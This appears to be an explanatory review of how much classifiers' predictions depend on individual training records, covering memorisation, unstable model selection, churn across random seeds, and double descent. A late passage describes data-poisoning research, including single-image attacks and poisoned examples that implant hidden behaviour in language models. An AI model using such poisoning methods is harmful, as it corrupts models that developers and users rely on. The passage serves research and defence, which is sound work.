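memorisation = P(predicts the label when trained with the example) − P(predicts it when trained without the example)

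where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. In the ten-point example, nearest neighbour assigns the relabelled point at 3 to class 1 only if that point is in the training set, so its memorisation is 1. For the threshold learner it is 0, because the prediction is class 0 either way. A highly memorised example is thus one whose own prediction depends on its being in the training set.

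Feldman starts from the fact that many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in different poses and settings. Some kinds will appear only once among n training examples. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all data, it will probably turn up again, and memorising its label will help with later cases, but if it is much rarer, memorising it has almost no benefit. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare its kind is, so it has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

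Failing to fit rare training examples can greatly increase a learner's error rate. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

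Some sensitivity to the training data is therefore necessary for accuracy, but only when a rare example's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours of the same kind, memorising it is unnecessary and may do harm. Feldman's argument also assumes that learning one example affects predictions for similar inputs. This is clearly plausible for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Feldman expects it to hold for deep networks too.

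Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, each containing 70% of the training images. For every image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the images had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

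They also looked for memorised images that helped networks classify particular test images of the same class. For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, at least one training image raised the chance of a correct prediction by 15 percentage points or more. In 1,298 of these cases, only one training image had such a large effect, and it usually looked like the test image. These figures probably overstate the effect of deleting one image from the full dataset, since a smaller training set contains fewer similar images to take its place. But they didn't count training images that made predictions worse.

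In a further test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once and then retrained only its last layer on each subset of the training data. This method needs much less computation, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples, so most of the memorisation must happen in the earlier layers. Studies that freeze those layers can therefore miss much of an example's effect.

The evidence outside image classification is weaker. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports support from language tasks but states that it is unclear whether the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first such test on language tasks, measured memorisation with influence functions, which are often inaccurate for deep networks.

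A memorised example may also affect predictions for inputs that don't closely resemble it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of extremely wide networks to look for the input whose average prediction changes most when one record joins the training set. Their result implies that this input is the record itself only if the record is very close to the other data or very far from it. At distances in between, the prediction for some other input changes more. In theory, adding one applicant's record to a bank's training data could therefore affect the decision about another applicant more than the decision about the applicant whose record was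 added.

### When near-tied models swap places

When two models fit the training data almost equally well, a small change in the data can reverse which one a learner picks. Suppose a bank trains a decision tree with only one split on 20 past loans, and the algorithm chooses the split that makes the fewest mistakes. Split A, on debt, misclassifies loans 1 and 2. Split B, on income, misclassifies loans 3, 4 and 5, so the algorithm chooses A. If the bank then corrects the label of loan 3, A misclassifies three loans and B only two. The algorithm now chooses B, and the boundary depends on income instead of debt.

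| Split | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (debt) | 2 (loans 1 and 2) | 3 (loans 1, 2 and 3) |
| B (income) | 3 (loans 3, 4 and 5) | 2 (loans 4 and 5) |

The algorithm now chooses B. With two classes, the splits disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so the predictions change for loans 1 to 5. These loans are a quarter of the data, and four of them have the same labels as before. The lowest number of training mistakes is still 2, so somebody who looked only at the training error would not notice the change.

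Relabelling one example can change the difference between two models' mistake counts by at most 2, because one model may make one more mistake while the other makes one fewer. If the best model makes at least three fewer mistakes than every other model, it will still be the best after any single example is relabelled. Deleting an example changes the difference by at most 1.

The number of predictions that change can be much larger than the number of labels that change. Two models that make a and b mistakes can disagree on as many as a + b training examples. For instance, if two models make 100 and 101 mistakes on 1,000 examples, they could disagree on 201 of them, and relabelling one example could be enough to make training select the other model. Models that make few mistakes must agree on most of the training examples, but they may still disagree on new inputs.

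In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) described this problem informally and in general terms, calling a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the resulting predictors. The main example was linear regression, which predicts a number by giving each feature a coefficient. Subset selection keeps only a few features, while ridge regression keeps them all but shrinks their coefficients.

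Subset selection is unstable because it either keeps a coefficient or sets it to zero. In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it leaves a coefficient unchanged if its size is at least some cut-off and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge regression instead divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, where λ controls the amount of shrinkage. If a small change in the data raises an original coefficient from 0.99 to 1.01, the coefficient after subset selection with a cut-off of 1 jumps from 0 to 1.01, while the coefficient after ridge regression with λ = 1 rises only from 0.495 to 0.505.

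Decision trees make many such choices. A tree with several levels can change even more than the one-split example, because a different first split sends different training examples to each branch, so every later split is chosen using different data. In *Bagging Predictors* (1996), Breiman included classification trees among the unstable procedures and proposed combining many of them as a remedy.

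Breiman counted k-nearest-neighbour methods as stable. This is consistent with the ten-point example, where the relabelling affected only nearby inputs. A larger k also reduces the effect of any one example. When a nearest-neighbour method predicts a number by averaging the values of the closest k examples, changing one of those values changes the prediction by only 1/k as much.

Breiman also listed neural networks as unstable, and added in *Arcing classifiers* that small changes in how a model is constructed can have large effects too. Bae and colleagues note that when a network has more weights than training examples, many different settings of the weights give the lowest loss, and the details of training determine which one it reaches. A small change in the data can then lead training to a different setting, and differences may grow as training continues.

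### An abrupt switch between two features

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) demonstrates such a switch on an artificial dataset. The dataset had 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, divided between two classes. Either of two features could separate the classes perfectly. The first feature was ε for one class and −ε for the other, so a single flat boundary at zero was enough. The classes alternated along the second feature. One class had the values −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the other had −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50, so a rule based on this feature needed 11 cuts.

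The other 98 dimensions contained only random noise. The researchers rotated the dataset randomly so that neither feature lined up with one of the network's inputs. They then trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units each on versions of the data with different values of ε.

When ε was below 0.2, the network almost ignored the first feature and learned the alternating pattern. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the first feature to separate the classes. The switch was abrupt, and it also occurred with different random seeds and with fixed starting weights, so run-to-run variation can't explain it.

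Test accuracy was 100% with either boundary. The two boundaries lead to different predictions only for inputs that combine one class's value of the first feature with the other class's value of the second, and the dataset contained no such inputs. If they appeared later, the predictions would depend on which boundary the network had learned.

A preference for large margins can't explain the switch either. The alternating boundary can be 5 units from every example, while at ε = 0.5 the flat boundary is only 0.5 away. The network also didn't always learn the simpler boundary, since it learned 11 cuts when one would have been enough. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to put all the examples of a class in one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible, and that such a solution suddenly becomes easy to find at about ε = 0.5. They acknowledge that other biases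 could contribute. One possibility is that the network learns a feature with very small values so slowly that it fits the data with the other feature first.

Each point moves by only 0.3 between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, while the noise typically places it about 10 units from the centre of its group. However, all 10,000 points move, and every point in a class moves in the same direction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a slight, systematic change in the data can give a network a completely different boundary, but it doesn't show that changing a few records would do the same.

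Other work supports parts of this account. The experiments by Shah and colleagues mentioned earlier used a similar dataset and found that networks relied on a single-threshold feature despite its smaller margin. Modas's 2022 thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, also discusses the sensitivity to training positions, but it isn't independent confirmation because Modas was one of the original researchers.

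### Moving a few real images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also changed the positions of a small number of real images. They started with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 of its 50,000 training images at random. They altered each one just enough to change the network's prediction, kept the original label, and trained the network further with the altered images in place of the originals.

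Afterwards, the boundary was much further from those 100 images in the directions the researchers had moved them. It changed far less near 1,000 images they had not moved. Test accuracy was 90% before and after.

Some movement was inevitable, because the altered images began on the wrong side of the boundary and the network had to fit their labels. The researchers also altered each image in the direction most likely to have an effect. Since they continued training an existing network, the result doesn't show how different two networks trained from scratch would be. The experiment is good evidence that a few images can reshape the boundary near themselves, but not that they can move it elsewhere.

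The researchers compare these images to support vectors, but the examples that determine where a network's boundary lies need not be the closest ones to it, which makes them much harder to identify.

A boundary can also disappear when the data no longer supports it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a network already trained on CIFAR-10 a few more passes of training on versions of the images without fine detail. Its boundary moved far away in the directions corresponding to fine detail, but its accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from about 93% to 91%.

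Moving training examples in one direction can shift the boundary in others. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the changes to the images were to broad patterns of light and colour, but the margins grew most in the directions of fine detail. Similarly, in the artificial dataset, a small change in the first feature determined whether the network used the second.

Koh and Liang showed that a deliberately chosen change to a single training image can make a classifier misclassify a test image. They used a network that distinguished dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images, and retrained only its last layer. For each of 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they used influence functions to search for an invisible change to one training image that would make the network misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335 test images, or 57%. Changing two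 training images was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. In a separate attack, altering one training image changed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

The most effective images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled ones, which already had a high loss. The image altered in the attack on the 30 photographs, for example, contained both a dog and a fish. A change that looks tiny to a person can also be large in the features that feed into the last layer, which draws the boundary. Measured in pixel values, an altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in those features, it moved by about the full average distance.

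## How many predictions change after a small data change, and is the data the cause?

Koh and Liang chose their training images, and the changes to them, to do as much damage as possible. A bank's training data usually changes for more ordinary reasons, such as a customer asking the bank to delete their record. Black and Fredrikson removed records at random and retrained the model to find out how many predictions this kind of change affects.

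For a person x and a training set S, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

LUF(x) = max over i and k of | P(k, S) − P(k, S without i) |

where P(k, S) is the probability that a model trained on S assigns x to class k, and i can be any record in S. The probability is over the random choices made during training. Because the formula takes a maximum, x gets a high value even if only one record in thousands matters to them.

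A common stability test measures how much the loss on a training example changes, on average, when that example is removed from the training data. This test can miss changes in the predictions for other examples. Black and Fredrikson construct a learner with three training examples that passes the test perfectly, even though each example's prediction changes when a different example is removed.

### Removing one record at random

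Black and Fredrikson trained a baseline network on each of five datasets, then 100 more per dataset (50 for the face photographs, which take longer to train on), each trained without one randomly chosen record. They kept the seeds, starting weights and hardware behaviour fixed, so training twice on the same records should give the same network. LUF(x) can therefore only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 if at least one removal changes the prediction for x.

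| Dataset | What the network predicts | Test accuracy | Removals | Predictions changed by at least one removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | 75% | 100 | About 7% |
| Adult (US census) | Income above $50,000 | 84% | 100 | About 10% |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | Whether a seizure is happening | 97% | 100 | About 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Type of clothing | 91% | 100 | 6% to 8% |
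| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Whether two photographs show the same person | 87% | 50 | About 77% |

Every removal changed at least one other prediction. Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and German Credit, with 800 training records, had about the same rates, so more data didn't obviously help. The network's high confidence in a prediction was also a weak sign that it would stay the same. On most of the datasets, a substantial share of the affected predictions had a confidence above 0.9.

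In one case from the Adult data, removing one person from the training set changed the prediction for someone who had little in common with him. When the training set included a 39-year-old man who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry, the network predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. Without him, it predicted that she didn't. Removing him changed 603 predictions in total, about 2% of the dataset.

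The last column of the table counts people affected by any of the removals, so it grows with the number of removals. If each removal changed the predictions for a new random 2.9% of people, 50 removals would be enough to affect 77% of them. On Adult, many of the same people's predictions seem to have changed repeatedly. If 2% was typical of one removal and the changes had fallen on people at random, 100 removals would have affected 87% of them, but the actual figure was about 10%.

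### What does the 12% figure count?

Black and Fredrikson report that 12% of a face-matching network's predictions changed across training sets that differed in one image, while its accuracy changed by less than 2%. They repeated the experiment for 25 people chosen at random but don't explain how they combined the 25 results.

The 12% is probably the effect of one removal, either on average or in the worst case, rather than the share of predictions that changed at least once. Black and Fredrikson describe a second experiment in an appendix, also with 25 removals, in which about 69% of predictions changed at least once.

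In the main face-matching experiment, some of the changed predictions may also have come from the random pairing of photographs. The network learned from pairs, and the program drew new random ones during training, so two runs could see different pairs even apart from the missing photograph. The second experiment used a fixed list of pairs and still had a rate of 69%, so the random pairs can't be the whole explanation. But the fixed list was much less varied, and the network's test accuracy fell to 76%, about 22 percentage points below its training accuracy. The network may therefore have been unusually dependent on individual photographs.

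Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many predictions become wrong. When there are only two classes, every changed prediction goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If 12% of predictions change and accuracy moves by less than 2 percentage points, then between 5% and 7% of all predictions have become wrong, and about as many have become right.

### Adversarial training and smoothing

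Adversarial training generally increased the number of people affected. The paper's introduction reports an increase of up to a factor of five, but its results section reports smaller increases, roughly a doubling on most datasets and nearly a tripling on German Credit. On Adult, one version of adversarial training raised the share of people affected from about 10% to about 25%. Black and Fredrikson suggest that the boundary may become more sensitive to each training example because adversarial training penalises inconsistent predictions in every direction around that example.

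Batch size, the number of examples a network learns from at each step, may also explain part of the increase. The appendix gives smaller batches for most of the adversarially trained networks (4 instead of 32 on German Credit, and 32 instead of 128 on Adult), and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that larger batches make training less sensitive to small disturbances. On the Seizure data, where the batch size was always 128, one version of adversarial training made no difference to the rate. The other version increased it, so batch size probably isn't the only cause.

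Randomised smoothing, another defence against adversarial examples, changed the rate by less than one percentage point on most datasets. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the network's predictions for them. This smooths the boundary slightly, but if removing a record moves the boundary a long way, the smoothed boundary moves too.

Black and Fredrikson ran the same test on linear classifiers, and far fewer predictions changed, except in face matching, where the linear classifier was right only 58% of the time. On every dataset but Fashion-MNIST, the predictions that changed were all uncertain, with a probability between 40% and 60%.

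### Resampling the training set

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, made much larger changes to the data. They built each training set by drawing records at random from the original, with replacement, so some records appeared several times and about 37% didn't appear at all. They trained 101 models this way and compared the models' predictions for each person in a test set.

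Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B_0 models predict class 0, B_1 predict class 1, and B is the total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B_0 × B_1 / (B × (B − 1))

It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

The COMPAS dataset contains criminal records and is widely used to study predictions of reoffending. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in its test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split about evenly, so the prediction was close to a coin toss. On an older version of the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, meaning that at most five models differed from the majority. Predictions on the Adult data were less consistent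 for men than for women.

These figures roughly indicate whether the court would have received the same prediction about a defendant if the developer had happened to collect a different sample of people. They don't measure how much one stranger's record matters, because each resample changes over a third of the data.

Random forests also make random choices during training, which may account for some of the disagreement. Logistic regression avoids this problem because repeated runs on the same data give practically the same model (as long as training penalises large weights). In the same paper, Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regression models on resamples of COMPAS. All of them predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another person, so differences in the data must have caused that disagreement.

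### How much changes when the data stays the same?

Retraining a neural network on identical data also changes its predictions. The share of cases on which two models disagree is called churn. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the region between the two models' decision boundaries. Both models can have the same accuracy.

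Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tried to find out which random element of training changes the most predictions. For each element, they trained 100 networks, varying that element and fixing the rest. On CIFAR-10, two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only their starting weights differed, 10.6% when only the order of the training images differed, and 10.5% when the only difference was tiny rounding variation in a graphics library. Varying everything at once gave 10.7%, so the effects are not additive.

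They then looked for the smallest disturbance that would have the same effect. They picked one weight in the first layer and changed it by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the networks were 31% and 41% accurate after three passes through the data, and both ended at about 90%. Across many such runs, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images.

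The same happened with most of the other networks they tried.

| Network and data | Disagreement when all random elements vary | Disagreement after a one-bit change to one weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small recurrent network predicting the next word | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.30% |

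MNIST was the exception, because the one-bit change produced only about half of the usual disagreement. In linear classifiers, the change altered no test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer was enough for the instability to appear.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment with a different network on CIFAR-10, multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, pairs of networks that differed only in that weight's starting value disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with different seeds. The gap was wider in shorter training runs, where pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images with one altered weight and about 8.5% with different seeds.

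Jordan also found that individual predictions can vary widely between runs while overall accuracy barely changes. Across 60,000 training runs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, and most of that came from the limited size of the test set. But one test image was classified correctly in 36% of runs, and another in 61%. Runs that classified one correctly were no more likely to classify the other correctly. Accuracy varied more between runs when the test data differed from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

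### How much churn is normal?

A result by Jiang and colleagues, which Jordan proves in a simpler form, gives a rough idea of how much churn to expect. It assumes that the runs are collectively well calibrated, so that if 70% of runs call certain images cats, 70% of those images really are cats. With two classes, suppose a share q of runs assigns an input to class 1. Two randomly chosen runs disagree about it with probability

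q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If a fraction q of training runs assign an input to class 1, two randomly chosen runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are calibrated, meaning that the input belongs to class 1 with probability q, a randomly chosen run misclassifies it with the same probability. The expected churn, which is the average disagreement over all inputs, therefore equals the error rate.

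This rule works well for some image networks. Summers and Dinneen's main network had an error rate of 10.0% and a churn of 10.7%. The rule works less well for their ImageNet network, which had an error rate of 28% and a churn of 21%. It fails completely for linear classifiers, which make the same mistakes every time. It also seems to be a poor guide to Black and Fredrikson's credit network, which was wrong about 25% of the time, though 100 removals together changed only about 7% of its predictions.

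So there is no standard amount of churn to subtract. To learn how much a data change matters, a researcher has to measure the churn for the same kind of network, trained the same way on the same task.

### Does fixing the seed isolate the data?

Black and Fredrikson's method fixes the seed, starting weights and hardware behaviour. If removing the man's record then changes the woman's prediction, the removal caused the change in one sense, because that particular run would have given her the other prediction if his record had stayed in the training set. This leaves aside the face-matching networks, which use random pairs.

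But Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that almost any other change might have altered the prediction too. A one-bit change to a single weight contains no information about the man. If that would have changed as many predictions as removing his record did, then removing the record mattered only because it disturbed training, and nothing in the record needed to be relevant to the woman's income.

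Removing a record disturbs training in at least two ways, even with a fixed seed. First, shuffling 999 records generally gives a different order from shuffling 1,000, so the removal probably changed the contents of most batches. A researcher could prevent this by keeping the original order and leaving a gap where the record had been. Second, even with the order preserved, the first batch with a gap produces slightly different weights from the original batch. Jordan reports that changing only the first batch of data has an effect similar to changing one weight.

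Kwok and colleagues studied this sensitivity more closely. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly, and then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with no other source of randomness. One type of disturbance imitated an extra training step on a random batch, so it is a reasonable proxy for a small change in the data.

To compare the finished networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recorded how far the loss rose above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. A large rise, or barrier, means training has led the two copies to separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier, but the same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through.

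Removing a record is likely to first affect training during or close to this early period. Black and Fredrikson's credit and seizure networks trained for 100 passes, so the removed record would have first appeared within the first 1% of training. It is also missing from every later pass. Lasting disturbances can matter even if they begin late. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random elements vary, and still found nearly the usual variation in accuracy.

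These findings have limits when applied to the credit and census networks. Barriers don't measure how many predictions change, and the experiments with the greatest instability used image networks. The credit and census networks were small and trained on tables, which may make them steadier. Still, the Adult network had a hidden layer, which was enough for instability in Summers and Dinneen's experiments.

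For comparison, Black and Fredrikson trained 100 networks on the same data with different seeds and counted changed predictions in the same way. Changing the seed changed more predictions than removing records did on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, but fewer on Adult and Seizure.

The first two results are what we would expect if the removals acted only as disturbances. The other two suggest that the content of the records mattered, since a disturbance alone shouldn't change more predictions than a completely new seed. But this evidence is weak because all 100 networks in a comparison are judged against one baseline network. If that baseline is unusual, the count will be high whatever caused the differences.

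### Which comparison would isolate the data?

A better test is to train many networks with the record and many without it, all with different seeds, and compare how often each group approves the applicant.

The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose that 60% of training runs approve an applicant whether or not a certain stranger's record is in the data. The record then has no effect on the applicant's chances. But if two runs with the same seed are no more alike than any other two runs, removing the record changes the decision with probability

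2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

After 100 such removals, at least one change is almost certain, so the fixed-seed method gives the applicant a LUF of 1 when the true value is 0. Even an applicant whom 99.9% of runs would approve has about a 10% chance of being counted as affected.

The assumption that a shared seed makes no difference is roughly true for Jordan's long training runs, where sharing everything except one altered weight reduced disagreement from 5.19% to 5.14%. It is false for linear classifiers, but a shared seed is harmless there, and a changed prediction does come from the data. Black and Fredrikson's linear results are therefore better evidence of a data effect than their network results, although the effect is smaller.

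Comparing many runs takes a lot of computation. For an applicant with a 60% chance of approval, 100 runs with the record and 100 without it estimate the difference in that chance with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 5,000 runs of each kind. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that testing every record separately multiplies the computation by the number of records.

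Taking the maximum over many records can also exaggerate the effect. If a researcher tests 100 records that have no effect, using 100 runs for each, the largest apparent effect will typically be around 16 points by chance. A sound study would have to identify the most influential record in one set of runs and measure its effect in another.

In their ImageNet experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks and left each training image out of about 600 of them, so they could test every image without training a new set of networks for each. They found that single training images had large effects on 2.9% of test images. A one-off disturbance can't explain these effects, because the experiment compared averages over hundreds of runs. This is the best evidence here that single examples have a real effect on a deep network's predictions. It also suggests a narrower effect than Black and Fredrikson's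 rates do, since the influential images usually resembled the test images, while the two people in the census example had little in common. However, the studies used different data and thresholds, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Researchers can also use a control that takes less compute. For each removal, they would train another network on all the records, but with a one-bit change to one weight. If the removals and the one-bit changes each change 2% of predictions, the removed records probably had no special effect. This control can't identify which records matter, but it needs only one extra training run per removal.

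The cause of a changed decision affects what the bank should do about it. If something in another person's record changed the decision, checking that record for mistakes may help. If any disturbance would have changed it, the bank could correct every record in the file and still give the applicant a different answer the next time it retrained. The applicant might reasonably object that the cause makes no difference to them, since a decision that depends on a rounding error is as arbitrary as one that depends on another person's record. Black and Fredrikson agree that a decision that changes with the random seed could also be unfair.

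### Fine-tuned language models

To sort complaints or detect spam, developers often take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. All fine-tuning runs of the same model start from almost the same weights, so we might expect the resulting classifiers to be more alike than ones trained from random weights.

Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were far more stable than networks with random starting weights, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Longer pre-training made image networks even more stable, but it didn't always do so for BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tune as a classifier. On two of the five tasks, including one where the model predicts whether a passage answers a question, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. OLMo, a more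 recent model that generates text, also became less stable with longer pre-training when fine-tuned on maths problems.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. For the smaller model, most of this variation was noise from the limited test set. The larger model's runs differed in actual quality, and their test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. For a model like that, comparing one run before a data change with one run after it gives almost no evidence about the effect of the data.

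*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tunes language models with different seeds on two standard collections of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and reports significant variation in both overall scores and individual predictions. These studies changed seeds or weights but not the training examples. They show that a baseline is necessary, but don't measure how many of a language model's predictions depend on a single record.

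Recent research on language models often lacks such a baseline. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews studies of how further training changes a model's internal workings, and finds none that compares the claimed change with the variation between repeated runs of the same training. In one study it discusses, 146 internal features passed a strict statistical test, but the feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs.

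### Deliberately chosen changes

An attacker who chooses which training examples to add or alter can change a classifier's predictions far more than removing examples at random would. This is called data poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples can become more effective as the share of clean data rises, contrary to the usual assumption. In several experiments with language models, poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves produced hidden behaviour once the researchers added similar clean examples. Similarly, in a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding correctly labelled images raised the success rate of the poisoning from 9.8% to 60.5%. The hidden behaviour appeared consistently in the circumstances that the poisoned data was meant to target and hardly ever elsewhere, so ordinary run-to-run variation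 can't explain it. Because the effect of an example can depend heavily on what else is in the training set, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

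## Are complicated boundaries more sensitive to the training data than simple ones?

The usual argument that they are goes like this. A flexible model can follow the accidents of its training set. Another training set has other accidents, so the model's predictions change. A rigid model can't follow the accidents in the first place, so it changes less. Statisticians express this through variance. If f̄(x) is the average score at x over many possible training sets, then

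variance = average over inputs and training sets of ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖²

Bias is the error that remains in the average score f̄. In a 1992 paper, Geman and colleagues gave the classic statement of the argument: "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance" (quoted in Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018, *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*).

In nearest-neighbour classification, a smaller k gives both a more intricate boundary and higher variance. Suppose that 90% of examples in some area belong to class 1. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, which has a 10% chance of being the less common one, so two classifiers trained on separate samples disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of inputs in that area. With k = 9, the majority vote rarely picks the less common class, and they disagree on only about 0.2%.

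Breiman nevertheless counted nearest-neighbour methods as stable, which is also correct. With k = 1, deleting a training example can change a prediction only if that example was the nearest to the point being classified. With 1,000 training examples, deleting one therefore changes at most 0.1% of predictions on average. The 18% comes from replacing the entire training set. So a complicated boundary can change a lot when the whole training set is replaced, even if deleting a single example usually has little effect.

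Linear regression also supports the argument up to a point. With N features, m training examples, and random noise of variance σ² in the numbers to be predicted, the average variance at the training inputs is

(N / m) × σ²

With 100 examples, this is 0.1σ² for 10 features and 0.5σ² for 50. But Neal and colleagues point out that it stops growing once there are more features than examples, because N is then replaced by the number of independent directions in the data, which can't exceed m. They also re-examined the 1992 paper's experiments on neural networks and concluded that the results didn't support the paper's claim about those networks.

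### Slices through three images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured complexity and reproducibility on the same networks. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them, where every point is a weighted blend of the three. They avoided planes through meaningless images, such as photographs with shuffled pixels, because the predicted class hardly varied there.

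To compare two networks, they recorded each one's predicted class at 2,500 points per slice and averaged over 500 slices:

reproducibility score = average of (points where both networks predict the same class) / (all points)

The fragmentation score is the number of connected regions in a slice, averaged over 1,000 slices. We can treat the ten-point example as a one-dimensional slice. Relabelling the point at 3 raises the number of nearest-neighbour regions from two to four. The old and new classifiers disagree only between 2.5 and 3.5, so they agree on eight ninths of the line from 1 to 10, which gives a reproducibility score of 89%.

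In the main comparisons, the networks were trained on the same data with different random seeds. Convolutional networks produced similar regions from run to run, and the widest of them was the most reproducible. The regions of fully connected networks were much more fragmented than those of the other designs.

The training algorithm also mattered. The table compares Adam, SGD (stochastic gradient descent), and SGD combined with SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation). Adam and SGD are standard algorithms for adjusting the weights. SAM looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

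| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

Each row uses one network design, so capacity can't explain the differences within a row. The scores understate how often the networks would agree in ordinary use, because most points on a slice are blends of images that don't resemble real photos. On real test images, the ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD agreed 96% of the time.

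### Shattered regions at width 10

Somepalli and colleagues then varied the capacity of ResNet-18 by changing its width, which sets the number of filters in each layer. The standard width is 64. They trained one set of networks on the correct labels and another on data with 20% wrong labels, using the same wrong labels each time.

With the wrong labels, networks of width 4 had smooth regions and made relatively few test errors, because they hadn't fitted the mislabelled images. At width 10, the slices broke into many small regions that moved when the seed changed, and test error peaked. The slices were less fragmented by width 20, and at width 64 the boundaries were smooth and reproducible again. With correct labels, fragmentation had a much smaller peak, at about width 7, and reproducibility dipped slightly, but test error had no visible peak.

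The network becomes able to fit its whole training set at a width of roughly 10. Training error reached zero at that width when the labels were correct. With noisy labels, a network of width 10 still failed to fit some of the wrong labels, and training error reached zero only at larger widths.

Most of the fragments at width 10 can't have been necessary to fit the mislabelled images, because wider networks fitted almost all of the same wrong labels with far fewer regions. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far each image was from the edge of its region in random directions. From width 10 upwards, this distance increased even for the mislabelled images, so the islands around them were growing while test error fell.

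Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern using different measures in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They measured how steeply the loss changes, and how sharply it curves, as the input moves away from a training image. Both peaked near the width where the network could just fit the training data, then fell as the network became wider. This also happened on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, so the peaks don't require deliberately wrong labels.

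### Double descent

As capacity grows in these experiments, test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training set, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent.

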